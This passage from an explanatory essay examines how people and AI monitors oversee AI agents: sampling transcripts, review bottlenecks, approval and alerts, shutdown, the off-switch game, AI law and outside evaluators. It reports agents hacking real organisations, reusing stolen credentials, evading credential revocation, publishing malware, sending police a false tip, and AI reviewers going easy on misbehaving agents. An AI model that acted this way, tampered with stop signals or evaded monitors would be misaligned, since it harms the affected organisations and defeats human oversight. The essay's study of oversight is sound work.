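With $p = 0.1\%$, the chance of seeing at least one bad run reaches 95% at about 3,000 runs. If the reader recognises only a fraction $d$ of the bad runs, $pd$ replaces $p$, and the number of runs needed for 95% confidence is $n \approx 3/(pd)$. A reader who recognises half of them therefore needs about 6,000 runs. If each run is ten pages long, reading 3,000 runs takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work.

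Catching one bad run is most useful when the others have the same cause and the company can fix it. Otherwise the rest go undetected. Even if reviewers find no problems in 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts, they can only be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all transcripts are bad. At 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean almost 50,000 bad ones each week.

Serious incidents can be much rarer than that. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found six in which a model had reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 randomly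 chosen runs.

Those runs were also hard to recognise. In four of them, the fictional target of a security exercise had the same name as a real internet domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The model's instructions said its environment was simulated and had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which ran the tests, knew this was false. A reader who believed the instructions would have thought the model was doing the exercise. If readers recognise only 1% of such runs, the sample needed at $p = 0.1\%$ grows from 3,000 to 300,000.

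The formula also assumes that the reader samples from the whole period. Suppose a company carries out a million runs a year, of which 1,000 are bad, and its reader checks 250 runs on one day each month. If the bad runs are spread evenly through the year, she has a 95% chance of finding one. If they all fall within three days, as the attack on Hugging Face did, her chance drops to about 10%, because she finds one only if a reading day falls in that period. Reading eight runs every day would bring the chance back to about 95%. But even a year of daily samples with no bad runs is weak evidence about next week if the company has just changed the model.

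An agent can also spread harm over several runs that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Reading more sessions individually doesn't solve this problem, because the evidence is in how the sessions connect. Anthropic now offers business customers automated monitoring that looks for patterns across requests. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, so the customer's security team has to do any human review.

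### What one company did when the volume tripled

Software companies already have this problem with code. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before the company adopts it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

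The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

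Reviewers commented more in total than before, since 21% of 3.1 times the volume is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and handled the extra load mostly by approving more changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. Perhaps the missing human reviews had caught little, or perhaps the harm takes longer to appear. He et al. claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality at one company that was unusually keen on AI. The result is less reassuring about misbehaviour, because developers don't undo a change if they haven't noticed its flaw.

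*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds that the extra review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some developers want a person accountable at every step, while others see human review as the obstacle to faster work. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

The pressure to drop human review comes partly from the time it takes. If writing code takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%, making the writing instantaneous speeds up the whole process only fivefold. Any further speedup has to come from spending less time on review. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

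### Attention and skill

Even with more time, reviewers may still miss problems because people tend to trust a system that is usually right, which researchers call automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. If people reading transcripts did equally badly, $d$ would be 45% and the sample of 3,000 would have to grow to about 6,700. This estimate is only a rough guide, because a cockpit is very different from a transcript.

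Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. People learn to judge work largely by doing it, so they lose practice when an agent does it for them. In the same article's example, a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no trial that measured such a loss. It also notes that Anthropic, whose data show heavy AI use in skilled work, declines to predict widespread loss of skill.

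Its proposed remedy is regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to practice flying without autopilot. A company could also measure its reviewers by adding known bad runs to the ones they read. If they catch 50 out of 100, $d$ is probably between 40% and 60%, at least for bad runs of that kind. The test would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, because they would know that some of the runs were bad.

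### AI systems that review AI systems

AI reviewers can review far more activity than people can. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. If each block took a person five minutes to check, seven people working eight-hour shifts could check them all.

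A model can review its own conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system that asks Claude, immediately after a response, whether the conversation involved potential harm. With Claude Fable 5, the system found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another automated system, so they don't reflect harm that both miss. At that false-positive rate, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms if only 0.1% of conversations were harmful.

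Investigators sometimes have to use AI to review activity. For its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each were two million tokens, or about 3,000 pages, a person would need 100 hours to read one and 65 working years to read them all. The investigators had only six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about \$400,000 in computing credits. At least 122 of the transcripts recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's own actions.

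The analysis agents made plain mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed those made by the agent that had started the main message board. The analysis agents greatly reduced the amount people had to read, but they still wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check because the reports and the underlying transcripts were both difficult to interpret.

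The reviewers' leniency is more worrying. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

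METR saw no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but couldn't rule it out. The same model had knowingly helped other agents with forbidden activity, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to hide what they did. The leniency could also have causes unrelated to the shared model. Most of the transcripts came from OpenAI's internal research model. A model from another developer might have been just as lenient, and giving it the same transcripts would help to separate these explanations.

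Extra copies of one reviewer have the same weakness as barriers that share a login server. Let $s$ be the share of bad runs that every copy misses, and let $m$ be the chance that a single copy misses any other bad run. The chance that all $k$ copies miss a bad run is

$$s + (1 - s)\,m^k.$$

With $s = 5\%$ and $m = 20\%$, one copy misses 24% of bad runs, two together miss 8.8%, and three together miss 5.8%. Adding more copies can't bring the miss rate below 5%. Pairing one copy with an unrelated model that also misses 24%, but makes independent errors, would lower the rate to 5.8%, the same as adding two more copies.

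METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that an investigation like this would have been impossible in six days without the agents. An AI reviewer seems well suited to choosing which transcripts people should read first, but much less suited to deciding that nothing is wrong with the rest.

### Before, during or after an action

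People can also save attention by choosing when to step in.

| When people step in | Delay | Cost in attention | Harm they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | None after the action, but the agent has to wait | High, since every request needs a decision | All of it, if they recognise the danger |
| Alert during an action | Seconds for software, longer for a person | One decision per alert, including false alarms | Whatever has not happened yet |
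| Review afterwards | Days to months | As much as the company chooses | Repeats, and damage that somebody can undo |

One of Anthropic's incidents shows why the timing of review matters. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. If publication had required a person's approval and that person had refused, no system would have run it. If an alert had led someone to remove the package within four minutes, only about one system would have run it, assuming the runs were evenly spaced. A person reviewing the activity the next day could only have warned the owners of all 15 systems.

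Approval prevents the most harm, but people could not approve every decision. If 30,000 agents each made 45 decisions an hour and each approval took one minute, a company would need 22,500 people on duty, or 225 if only 1% of decisions required approval. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent that handles tasks while its user is away, requires approval for only some actions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Duet asks before making payments, deleting information or sending potentially sensitive messages. It shows the user the proposed content and recipient, and the approval request sits outside the model, so text the agent reads cannot grant approval. Some actions, such as trading securities, are forbidden even with approval.

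Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without individual approval more often, which is some sign of this fatigue among programmers. They may have become careless, or they may have learned which actions are safe and now focus on stepping in when something goes wrong.

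Alerts leave people with less to review, but they only help where the company has switched them on. Anthropic's test runs lacked the monitoring it uses on its public models, and the company says this monitoring would have blocked the behaviour. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that the company has since built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and can block the action and alert a person.

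Reviewing activity afterwards can uncover a problem long after it happened. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on web pages, sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police department's filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic responded to such cases by cutting off internet access for all its internal tests.

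The researcher could use all three with her agent. She already approves its code before it reaches the main servers. She could add an alert for any timed run that reads less than the full dataset, and read a random sample of the remaining edits each week. But an alert that goes off while she is asleep won't prevent anything until she wakes up, unless the software can pause the agent without her.

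## Shutdown, outside inspection and law

If an alert goes off while the researcher is asleep, the monitoring software has to stop the research agent without her. It can send the agent a message telling it to stop, but an agent that controls its own inputs could replace the message. The software can also take away the agent's passwords, processors or electricity, which works regardless of what the agent reads.

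| What people use | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stop message | The agent reads it and ends its work | The message never reaches the agent, or the agent carries on |
| Withdrawing credentials | Other systems refuse the agent's requests | The agent has other credentials, or its work needs none |
| Withdrawing computing time | Control software ends the agent's processes | A process survives elsewhere, or the agent can command the control software |
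| Cutting the electricity | The machines stop | Other people's work stops too, and the machines lose any evidence held only in working memory |

After OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in July 2026, the agents soon found others. Some gained administrator access to a research cluster, which normally allows a user to start and stop other programs there. A cut-off mechanism is therefore independent of an agent only if the agent cannot reach it.

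The researcher could also make stopping the default. If the agent's credentials expire every hour unless a separate program renews them, a failed monitor or a lost message ends the work. But legitimate work also stops whenever the renewal program breaks.

### The off-switch game

Cut-offs work only while people can use them, so it would help if the agent had no incentive to interfere with them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

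Suppose the research agent is the robot, and the action is to install its new training program on the main servers. It believes that this is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6, because the program is faster, and −10 with probability 0.4, because the program would damage the next model. The researcher knows which is true. The agent's options are worth

$$\text{acting: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2,$$

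$$\text{switching itself off: } 0,$$

$$\text{waiting: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

Waiting is better by 4 because the researcher stops only the harmful installations. In general, let $U$ be the action's value and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$, the agent's expected gain from waiting for the person's decision, is never negative if the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. In that case, it is positive if the agent thinks its action could be either good or bad. An agent that is certain the installation is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting.

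This result depends on the person's signal arriving unaltered. If a "stop" reaches the agent as a "go" with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 4e$. When every "stop" becomes a "go", waiting is worth 2, the same as acting.

An agent with the aim that the game assumes has a reason to protect the signal, because it would lose by tampering with it, but an agent whose aim is a high score has no such reason. Suppose its score is 10 if the program goes in and 0 if it doesn't. Acting is then worth 10 to the agent and waiting only 6, even though the researcher and the facts are the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test look more like this second agent, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that training a language model produces the first kind.

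The person also has to judge well. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the action is good, and suppose the person makes the right decision with probability $q$ in either case. Then

$$\text{waiting: } 10(p + q - 1), \qquad \text{acting: } 10(2p - 1),$$

so waiting beats acting only if $q > p$. At $p = 0.6$, the researcher has to be right more than 60% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure would not wait for a researcher who is right 90% of the time, because acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5.

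It is sometimes sensible for an agent to prevent people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But preventing shutdown is dangerous if the agent is 95% sure it is right and turns out to be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

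A closed digital system can also affect how well the person judges. The researcher relies partly on the agent's report to decide about the installation. If the report makes every program look good, she allows them all, and waiting is worth 2 again even though her signal arrives intact. The original game leaves out a person's uncertainty about the robot's plans. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who see only part of the situation, which is closer to her position.

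### Copies, dependence and automatic stops

Ending a process leaves the model's parameters on disk, and anyone with access can start it again. The same model may also be running elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and investigators find each one with probability 99.5%, independently. On average they miss five, and the probability that they find them all is

$$0.995^{1000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

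After OpenAI stopped using its research model, it needed four more days to find and shut down every copy, even though the copies were on its own computers and it had its own records to work from. If a copy reached someone else's server, the company would also need the owner's cooperation or a court order.

Dependence makes people slower to use a cut-off that works perfectly. A company that weighs only money will stop a service when

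$$p_h H > C,$$

where $p_h$ is the probability of harm, $H$ its cost and $C$ the cost of stopping. A 1% chance of \$10 million in damage is worth \$100,000, so the company stops an agent whose absence costs \$20,000. Two years later, if half its staff rely on the agent and an outage costs \$500,000, the same alert no longer justifies a stop. The company can keep $C$ low by maintaining another way to do the work, but it has to pay for this while nothing is wrong.

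Laboratories have begun to hand some of these decisions to software. According to Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells monitoring tools, Anthropic advises firms that test its models to use a monitor that is given the agent's permitted actions in advance. The monitor should watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the exercise if the agent breaks the rules. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, however, staff are responsible for the pause.

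Thirty minutes is short compared with the attack on Hugging Face. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours. But a time limit helps only after somebody takes an alert seriously. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. These rules also apply to tests and training, where a false alarm wastes little more than computing time, unlike in a service that people depend on.

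### Systems that only their developer can see

The company controls all of these cut-offs. If its staff misread an alert, someone outside the company would have to notice the mistake, but outsiders usually learn about an AI system by using it. Customers complain about a released model, and researchers and journalists test it. When a system is in internal use, meaning that only its developer uses it, outsiders get none of this evidence.

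*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, says such systems are the least transparent to AI researchers and the least understood by them. It describes what companies' internal use of AI might involve and how it could go wrong, while acknowledging that outsiders know little about current practice. It treats this lack of information as a governance problem in itself. Some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, but experts cited in the report see a potential loophole.

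The systems inside a company can also be riskier than the ones it sells. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request. Internal agents may have permission to change code, start training runs and use other AI systems on the developer's servers, which a customer's chatbot normally can't do.

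Kwon and Casper compare oversight of AI with oversight of two other industries. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a drug on people. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose before release. Regulators therefore need information to know what to ask for, but can't get it without asking.

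### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now apply to some degree to the internal use of AI systems. The duties and gaps described below follow Kwon and Casper (January 2026).

| Rule | Date | Duties that bear on internal use | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Code published 10 July 2025; duties apply from 2 August 2025 | A safety and security framework; reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life; a new assessment after a material change | The developer decides which changes are material; detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
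| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | No definition of "extensively", a word that triggers duties; no register of developers; no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | The same undefined word; no protection for whistleblowers; no independent verification |

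New York settled the Act's final text only in spring 2026, so some duties may differ in detail from this list. The main duties had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

The EU rules cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. A coding agent that also maintains the company's products would not qualify for that exemption. An agent that only runs experiments is harder to classify, particularly if its experiments influence the next commercial model.

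Training and testing are an even harder case, because duties that begin with internal use could miss them. Kwon and Casper define internal use as the stage at which a system is operational and doing useful work, as distinct from development. By that definition, the worst known incident, in which OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face, happened before internal use, because the company was still training and testing the model. The EU's incident reporting covers a model's whole life, so it is better suited to such cases.

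Quarterly reports also suit products better than agents. The research agent tries about sixty changes a night, or about 5,400 in a 90-day quarter. An accurate summary written in March could describe very little of what is running in June. Kwon and Casper find nothing in the California or New York laws that defines which changes require an earlier update.

Incident deadlines have a similar weakness, because a company can report only what it has noticed. If the attack on Hugging Face qualified as a reportable incident and the reporting period began around 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen around 23 July and a 15-day deadline around 4 August. Both dates are more than eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet on 26 May.

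The US Congress is considering several bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let regulators request code, data and model parameters, but Kwon and Casper find that regulators could enforce the Act only when a company releases a system. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* links two more bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, to independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. In the article, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says companies still report incidents like OpenAI's voluntarily. That is true of federal law, but California requires some reports.

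### METR's request and the August investigation

Outsiders have no legal right to inspect internal systems, so they have done so by invitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use themselves for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies provided their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The number shows that such behaviour was not confined to one company, but it cannot be converted into a rate because METR did not count the runs without an incident.

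On 28 July 2026, METR asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the most serious ones. The next day, METR staff arrived at OpenAI to examine the attack on Hugging Face, under terms that fell well short of that request.

| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
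| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a small part of the activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Answers from some OpenAI staff while on site |
| Searches of the training data for the cause | Nothing, since causes in training were outside the agreed questions |
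| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days, over three visits |

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. This was a sensible way to make sure nobody restarted it, but it also prevented the investigators from reproducing its behaviour under slightly different conditions. A company could avoid this conflict by keeping one copy on isolated machines for investigators, though it would then have to protect that copy.

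Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, says the agreement left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the affected systems, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

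The time limit probably affected the findings. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days, and that they learned some of the main ideas, including how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. OpenAI had at first invited the team for two days. It deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, but a report written after the first visit would have been much poorer.

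Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a more serious criticism of the investigation's scope. The investigation left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he thinks is probably more important for judging the incident and the repairs. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to support future investigations better.

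METR's investigators say in a footnote to their report that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free computing credits. Investigators with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

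### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month leading developers signed an accord at the White House that included outside auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the oversight is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine.

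Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. This seems right, since a critical report could put that other business at risk.

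The right to publish caused more trouble. Amodei had promised publication of key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

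Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

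These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Even when evaluators have deep access, readers may see little of the evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the information METR had found most useful for judging how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

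OpenAI's progress has been slower and more contentious. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and evaluators learn much less from staff who are afraid.

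On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
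- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have agreed only provisionally on a further study of its monitors.
- Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour, and can't publish results about models that are only in internal use.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

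Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. They are short, they give no access to the company's internal chat, and they limit which staff the evaluators can talk to. None of the four studies is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The restriction on Transluce also matters for internal use, because it withholds results about the models that nobody else outside the company can test.

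Apollo has also agreed not to publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

### The case for confidentiality

The companies' worries about access are at least partly justified. The facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, such as how the company trained it and what it can do, are often the facts most valuable to a competitor. Evaluators may work with several developers and later take jobs at one of them. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone working inside one laboratory from working inside another at the same time.

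Outside organisations can also have information stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR tries to limit the damage from a leak by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and telling only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

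Giving outsiders a powerful model can also create a containment risk. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. It is therefore probably safer to keep a model's parameters on the developer's machines and have the evaluator visit than to put them on the evaluator's machines.

These arguments support some restrictions much better than others. In a review of OpenAI's monitoring software in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. These rules protect secrets without hiding the results. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. Publishing only a summary is also defensible, because a full account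 might have helped someone evade the monitors.

The evaluators could not independently reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything, and they had not verified its repairs. A competitor would learn very little from being told that a redaction exists and whether it affects the conclusions. The August report on Hugging Face included such a statement. Reuters reports that METR has asked developers to disclose redactions and limits on access, and to allow private interviews with staff.

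Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, and they propose a common way to describe levels of access. With an agreed scale, a regulator could require a particular level of access for a particular risk, and readers could distinguish the access given on a six-week visit from an employee's without studying the contract.

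Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property. Public inspectors with a legal duty of secrecy could see more than a private evaluator who may later work for a competitor, and the developer could not choose them or withdraw their access. A public inspection agency would still need staff who understand the systems, and most of those people now work for the developers or for the small groups that the developers invite in.
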